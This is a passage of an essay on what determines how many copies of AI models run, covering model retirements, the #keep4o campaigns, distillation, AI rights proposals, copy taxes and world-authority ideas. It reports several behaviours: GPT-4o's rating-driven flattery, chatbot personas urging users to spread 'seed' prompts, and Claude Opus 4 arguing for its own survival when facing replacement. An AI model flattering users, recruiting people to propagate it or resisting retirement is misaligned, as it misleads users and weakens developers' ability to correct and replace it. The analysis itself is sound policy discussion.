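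The 13-fold figure may also overstate the fall in cost that matters to an owner. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes retries and human checking, and expected the price of a finished, trustworthy job to fall much more slowly. Another suspected that investors were covering some of the cost by letting AI companies run at a loss. If so, investors are paying for part of the population, much as Hanson's lenders would, except that they finance the owner rather than the mind. There is also a limit to how finely people can divide a job. In July 2026 Epoch AI published an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that the difficulty of splitting up and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

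### What customers have kept and what they have lost

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is the best-documented case of customers trying to decide a model's future. OpenAI's own measurements also favoured a trait in the model that the company then had to remove.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including some alarming plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but people in a trial had liked it, and the company relied on the quantitative results when it decided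 to release the update.

Users' approval of individual answers had therefore favoured flattery. The owner overrode that preference once the flattery became public and embarrassing. A milder version that was hard to mock might well have stayed.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users immediately protested under the hashtag #Keep4o and, according to VentureBeat, argued that GPT-4o's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness made it uniquely valuable. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, and it restored the model only for them.

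OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, ending a six-month reprieve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1 percent of users by then chose it on a given day. That share understates demand, because most users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even 0.1 percent could mean several hundred thousand people.

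OpenAI wrote that the people who had asked for GPT-4o liked its warmth, and that it had used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI thus carried a trait customers wanted into other models and retired the model that had it. Because developers can do this, popularity does much less to keep a model in use. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

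After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, outside programs could still use it through the company's API, though OpenAI withdrew the version tuned for chat. Companies usually retire models to free up computing capacity. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the need to make room for new releases as the company's reason. Much the same happened to farm horses, except that an old model can still have thousands of willing customers when its owner finds a better use for the chips.

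### Buyers or carriers

The second campaign for GPT-4o was louder than the first. Users planned demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The #keep4o movement called the model's retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Other users began building substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

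Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back were customers who had paid for it and built creative work or accessibility tools around it. But a model that makes people fond of it also gains defenders, whether or not anything in the model aims at that. In that sense the model has influence through its users, and GPT-4o stayed available for six more months as a result.

One way to tell the two groups apart is to ask what would have satisfied them. Someone who wants a warm model should accept any model that is equally warm. Someone who will accept only GPT-4o, and who recruits others to its cause, is helping that particular lineage. The campaign seems to have included both kinds of people, and many may have had both motives. Either way, they had influence only through OpenAI, which owns the model. Paying customers got the model back in August, when OpenAI had just upset a large number of them at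 once, but a smaller group failed to do so in February.

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, collects cases, many involving GPT-4o, in which chatbots took on a mystical persona over long conversations and talked of awakening. Some users came to see the persona as a partner. They posted its manifestos online, along with "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. In some cases, the persona had encouraged them to post this material.

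If these reports are accurate, they describe something like mind-driven copying paid for by other people. They should be read with caution, because Lopez found the cases in public posts and so would have missed people whose chatbot never suggested posting anything, or who ignored the suggestion. Chatbots also tend to match the tone of whoever is talking to them, and many stories feature machines that wake up and want allies, so a persona that asks a user to spread the word may just be playing a role it was given.

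Nobody seems to have measured whether such personas can sustain themselves. Suppose one affected user in ten posts a seed, five people try each seed, and one in five of them ends up with a lasting persona. Each persona would then lead to 0.1 new ones, and their number would dwindle unless new cases kept arising independently. Selection would still operate on the seeds, because those that include a request to repost them would make up a growing share of the seeds online. But a seed changes only a conversation, not the model's weights, so it has no lasting effect on the model unless a developer later trains on the posts.

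### When the owner loses control

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over copying. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Weights sometimes become public without the developer's consent. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

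Publishing a model has much the same effect as giving many firms the right to copy the digital lawyer, which in the earlier example doubled the number of copies and left no profit. Anyone can sell the services of an open model, so no seller can charge much more than the model costs to run. The 1.9 billion agents in Li and Bye's estimate assume such a model. Publication moves the decision about copying from one owner to many, but the model still doesn't make that decision. If nobody finds a published model useful, it stays on a server with no instances running.

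Distillation lets a competitor reproduce some of a model's abilities without the weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended it in July as standard practice. One unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

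If the accusation is true, a model's abilities have spread against its owner's wishes, but this doesn't show that the model's own wishes caused the spread. The companies that train on its answers want a cheaper competitor, and they choose which answers to collect. They would have little reason to reproduce any attachment the original had to its own survival, and some reason to train it out. Every customer can collect answers, so this copying becomes harder to prevent as the owner sells access more widely.

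### Whether a model's own wishes make a difference

The clearest evidence that developers pay any attention to a model's preferences comes from Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released or used heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about future models, though it did not commit to acting on them.

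Anthropic tried the interview first on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was generally neutral about being retired, according to the company's account quoted in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025). It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to a particular model. Anthropic did both. Neither request would have led to more copies of Claude Sonnet 3.6, and the company retired it as planned.

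Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full deprecation process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interviews, the model said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter with a weekly essay. It also stayed available to all paying users. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* lists the company's reasons as user demand, safety and uncertainty about whether AI models have moral status. The newsletter follows fairly directly from the model's stated wish. The model's continued availability is harder to attribute, because Opus 3 also had devoted users.

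A model's apparent wishes can matter in a less direct way. Anthropic notes that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. The company gives such behaviour as one reason for its commitments, since a model that expects deletion might do something harmful to avoid it. If that reasoning is sound, models that object to retirement may get better terms than models that don't, even if they are only imitating what people write about death. So far, though, the terms require little of Anthropic, because a stored file uses no processors and the company alone decides whether to run it again.

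These interviews are weak evidence about what a model would do if it owned itself. Anthropic chose the questions and decided what to offer, and its training affects how a model talks about its own retirement. Claude Sonnet 3.6 had no income and no power to refuse, so its neutrality about retirement doesn't show whether it would have paid for copies with its own money. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran in 2026 don't show this either, because OpenAI could run that many by having the right to copy them and several million dollars to spend on a mathematics problem.

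## Rules on who may copy a mind

The law treats AI systems as property, so OpenAI did not need its agents' consent to run 10,000 of them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that if a future AI with its own goals were treated this way, no court would enforce its contracts, and its owner could take whatever it earned and delete it for refusing a task. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have already ruled out legal personhood for AI (an analysis of such laws is cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, 2026). These laws prevent a mind from holding the right to copy, but they don't limit how many copies an owner can make.

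Digital minds may themselves press for a change. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. They used a narrower definition of a digital mind than usual, requiring subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that someone would create such a mind by 2030, and a 65 percent chance by 2100. The experts expected many of these minds to claim consciousness and rights, and the public to disagree about whether to believe them. Some of the experts study digital minds for a living, so they probably take the idea more seriously than most people do.

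### Central control

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep AI reproduction under complete central control. In a reply to Boudry, they cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that scientists knew before COVID-19 how new diseases pass from animals to people, and that stricter regulation could have made such transmission less likely. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), even Boudry agrees that it matters who controls reproduction.

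A central authority could choose almost any population size. If it behaved like the single owner in the contract lawyer example, it would stop at 400 copies instead of the 800 that competing owners made. It could also approve fewer copies for safety, or many more to win a war.

Central control would stop minds from copying themselves on their own initiative, but a wish for copies could still spread if it made minds work harder and the authority approved the hardest workers. The authority would also have to judge minds by their behaviour, and Müller and his co-authors think breeders who do this will miss rare but catastrophic faults. If one authority approved every lineage, a fault it missed could end up in most of the population.

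Regulators also need to know which systems to control. Rana and Singh want them to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks, because a rule about AI reproduction is hard to apply without measurable thresholds. Published models are even harder to regulate because anyone with enough hardware can already run a copy, so the authority would have to monitor the hardware.

### Minds that keep their earnings

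Hanson expected integrating uploads with humans to be safer than controlling them. He observed that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because blond people might be next. He expected segregated groups to rebel more often, so he would let uploads live and work among humans, and lend and trade through the same institutions. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

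Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, reach a similar conclusion using game theory. They would give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. In their model, an AI and humanity each gain 3 from every honest exchange, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more from trade than it would have from a successful attack. The figures are illustrative, and the model ignores the usual preference for getting rewards sooner. In their typical exchange, the AI provides a new vaccine and gets computing power to use as it likes.

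The AI might like to run copies of itself on those computers. The right to make contracts could let it finance a large population of copies, as with Hanson's loans to uploads, even if the original were poor and did not particularly want company.

Salib and Goldstein reject a right to reproduce for AI systems. They write that if AI systems could replicate "without any oversight", their numbers could soon exceed the human population by orders of magnitude. An AI that could coordinate with many copies of itself might also expect to gain more by attacking humans than by trading with them. Their model has only two players, so it can't show how many copies would be too many.

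They object to copying without oversight, which would still allow copying under a permit, but they don't design a permit system. They suggest regulators could require AI systems to log how they use computing power and to hand over copies of their weights. Penalties for breaking safety rules would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, because an offence such as secret self-improvement may harm nobody at first. If regulators issued permits for copies, their criteria would determine which values spread, much as an owner's preferences do now.

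Copying also threatens the trade that is supposed to keep peace between humans and AIs. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one reader objected that humans would soon have nothing to sell, because more efficient workers could appear on demand. Salib and Goldstein answer that even an AI that is better at everything has a limited supply of something. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more. If it is short of energy, humans are in trouble, because they need energy too. Unlimited copying makes the second case more likely, since a population that keeps growing will eventually run short of energy as well as chips.

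Other proposals go further. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests granting self-ownership and the right to make contracts to AI agents that ask for autonomy. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing resources it needs to exist. Owning its weights would in practice give the AI the right to copy itself. The claim to computing resources is a harder problem, because if every copy counts as a separate AI, each would be entitled to computing resources of its own.

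### What counts as one owner

In AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the host Daniel Filan asked whether one AI would be a set of weights, the weights plus the software around them, or each new conversation. Salib doubted that there was a natural answer. He would choose whatever unit the law could track easily and whose members mostly wanted the same things, and he pointed out that households used to hold property as a unit, usually in the father's name. Under such rules, the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's mathematics project could count as one owner or as 10,000 separate owners.

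Even if minds own themselves once they exist, developers would still have a large influence on the population because they could decide which new lineages begin. Filan suggested that a mind might have the right to refuse changes to itself but not to stop someone from changing a copy of it. A developer could then let one version go free and keep training another. Salib thought the free version would probably have more to fear from newer versions than from humans, since the newer versions would need the same scarce inputs as it did.

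Developers also need to recover their costs. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a shorter statement of Salib and Goldstein's case, suggests giving developers a share of what their AIs earn. Filan used 15 percent as an example, and he and Salib liked the idea of a cap, after which the AI would owe nothing. In the lawyer example, a copy that costs 20 a day to run would have to earn about 23.50 to cover a 15 percent share. If the lawyer added copies until a new one would only break even, she would stop at about 765 while the share lasted and at 800 once she had paid it off, so a share of this size would hardly affect the population.

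### Taxing copies

If voters demand protection from competition, Hanson would rather tax uploads and copies than ban them, and give the money to the people who would otherwise lose out. A ban in one country would move the technology to another, and a worldwide ban might only drive copying underground. Delay would also favour fewer lineages, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. The first uploads could then run fast and multiply before anyone else had a chance, and copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job.

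In the lawyer example, a tax of 30 a day on each copy would make competing owners stop at 500 copies instead of 800 and would raise 15,000 a day. A legal limit of 500 would result in the same number of copies, but the 15,000 would go to whoever held the permits.

Hanson noted that the tax, counted per copy, takes money from the poor and gives it to people who are relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might provoke the kind of revolt that integration is meant to prevent, but he did not say how heavy they would have to be.

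Salib and Goldstein suggest taxing large fortunes to reduce inequality, but such a tax could encourage minds to copy themselves. A mind with a billion dollars could avoid the tax by dividing the money among a thousand copies with a million each. To prevent this, the government would have to tax each lineage of copies as a single taxpayer.

A flat tax on copies slows selection for eager minds but does not reverse it. In the earlier example where minds paid for their own copies, eager minds grew from half the population to 89 percent in ten rounds. A tax that doubled the price of a copy would reduce that share to 76 percent and the final population from about 1,200 to about 340. The share of eager minds would still grow because they spend 3.6 times as much on copies as ordinary minds do. To hold their share steady, the government would have to charge them 3.6 times as much per copy, which would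 give them a strong reason to hide their eagerness.

### Bostrom's case for a world authority

Bostrom proposes treating different kinds of minds differently. He wants to protect minds that are conscious and do some things for enjoyment, because he fears they would lose to leaner competitors. He sees little hope of keeping those competitors from arising, since growth and learning can produce them even when copying is perfect, so he would change what makes a mind successful. A government could ban minds from outsourcing their thinking to specialised modules, but a lot of useful work would be lost. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that do without it. The tax would leave outsourcing in place where it is most productive, and the tax office would only have to observe what minds do.

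Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that minds that value enjoyment would protect it with their own money. More productive minds might rob them or persuade governments to favour other interests. Their own values, or those of their descendants, might drift. And a million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future while each leaves the others to pay for it. To guard against drift, he suggests that an upload could copy itself before making a change and give the copy the power to undo the change if the copy thought it was for the worse.

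A country that adopted these policies alone would lose output. If a rival's economy gained 1 percent on it every month, the country's share of their combined output would fall from 50 percent to 23 percent in ten years. Selection would then act on states instead of individuals. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might drop the policies well before its rivals overtook it. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, could keep them.

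This argument applies only to rules that make a country less productive. By Hanson's reasoning, minds that copy themselves just to have copies will fall behind financially in the long run, so a country that discouraged such copying might lose nothing by acting alone, and could even gain. The problem Bostrom describes would arise if a country limited useful copies to keep wages up, or subsidised leisure.

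Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. It could allow a very large population, since its purpose is to influence which minds multiply. It would still have to select for obedience in some places. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist in distant space a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, one of which would require the colonist's offspring to share that desire. He admits that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. This risk is hard to compare with the one the singleton is meant to remove, because Bostrom doesn't claim that the second would happen by default.

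### Votes and payments for every copy

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that freedom of reproduction would have to be different for digital minds, somewhat as campaign-finance laws restrict the political speech of billionaires. They also argue that whoever starts an instance, as well as its original developer, should consider its welfare if it has moral status. If lawmakers enforced such a duty, every copy would cost a little more, whether an owner or the mind itself made it.

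Voting shows why rules made for humans fail when minds can be copied. If digital minds outnumbered people and each had a vote, Shulman and Bostrom see a choice between changing democracy and accepting that humans will be a tiny minority of the electorate. That shift could happen within a day. Suppose 200 million humans vote and a copy costs 20 dollars a day to run. For 4 billion dollars, someone could start 200 million copies on the morning of the election and delete them that night. If owners held the right to copy, they would in effect control those votes.

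A guaranteed income for every copy fails even faster. A government that paid each digital mind its running cost of 20 a day, out of a budget of 1 billion a day, could support 50 million minds. A single mind that wanted to replicate, and whose lineage doubled every month, would exhaust that budget in 26 months, or in 28 if the budget doubled every year. Bostrom points out that even colonising space at the speed of light would not help, because the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, while the population could grow exponentially.

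The government could instead divide a fixed budget equally among everyone. Minds eager to replicate would then keep copying themselves until the payment fell to the cost of running one more copy. If that cost were 1 a day and a human needed 50 a day to live, the payment would fall to 1 and no human could survive on it.

Of all the rules, a guaranteed payment for each copy would most directly favour minds that want to replicate, because they would no longer have to satisfy an owner, a lender or a customer to get copies. If owners could collect the payments, they would have a reason to run even copies that did no work. A lasting guarantee therefore needs either a limit on copying or a total payment that does not rise with the number of copies.

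Shulman and Bostrom also consider fixed shares that copying cannot dilute. Digital minds might get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, the humans' share would equal everything the world produces today. The digital minds could then multiply as they liked, but they would have to divide their own share among more minds.

### One vote for a whole lineage

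In January 2015, a participant in the online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* proposed treating an original and all its copies as one "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and one basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. The unit could make as many copies as it could support and govern itself as it chose. Another participant suggested holding the whole unit responsible for a member's crimes. Hanson had suggested much the same in 1994, adding that families could buy insurance so that members would not have to pay for one another's offences.

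Suppose a hundred lineages each receive 1,000 a day, and a copy costs 20 a day to run. Ten lineages are eager to copy, spend everything on copies, and have 50 members each. The other ninety have one comfortable member each. The eager lineages contain 85 percent of all minds but still have only a tenth of the votes and payments. They could grow further only through copies that earn enough to cover their own running costs. The wish for copies has spread without reducing the other lineages' votes or payments, but a critic in the reading group pointed out that most minds now live in crowded and fairly poor lineages.

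Protecting the members of a lineage is a harder problem. Under the proposal, a lineage that ran out of money could delete some members, or perhaps merge their memories into others. One critic observed that there is no clear line between an exact copy and a child who resembles its parent. At some point a member must gain the right to leave and the right not to be killed by its relatives, but if a copy changes a little every year, there is no obvious point at which that should happen. The proposer suggested something like child protective services for abused members. The critic replied that a ban on abuse would give members little protection, because a lineage that can legally kill them can also threaten them with death.

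Letting members leave would restore the original incentive to copy, because each departing group would become a new unit with its own votes and income. One of the proposer's ideas was to let every unit split once in a set number of years. With a split every ten years, the number of units could grow by about 7 percent a year, and the payments could grow as fast. Another idea was an annual quota tied to economic growth. Applicants would wait inside their old lineage or run very slowly until a place opened. A quota would keep the payments affordable, but the places would tend to go to lineages that were keen to divide.

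Lineages that spent their income on leisure would also need protection from more efficient ones, which might attack them by force, hacking, persuasion or politics. The proposer assumed that some authority with a monopoly on force would prevent this. The critic answered that almost any system would work under an authority that can enforce any law, and that explaining where the authority comes from leads back to Bostrom's singleton.
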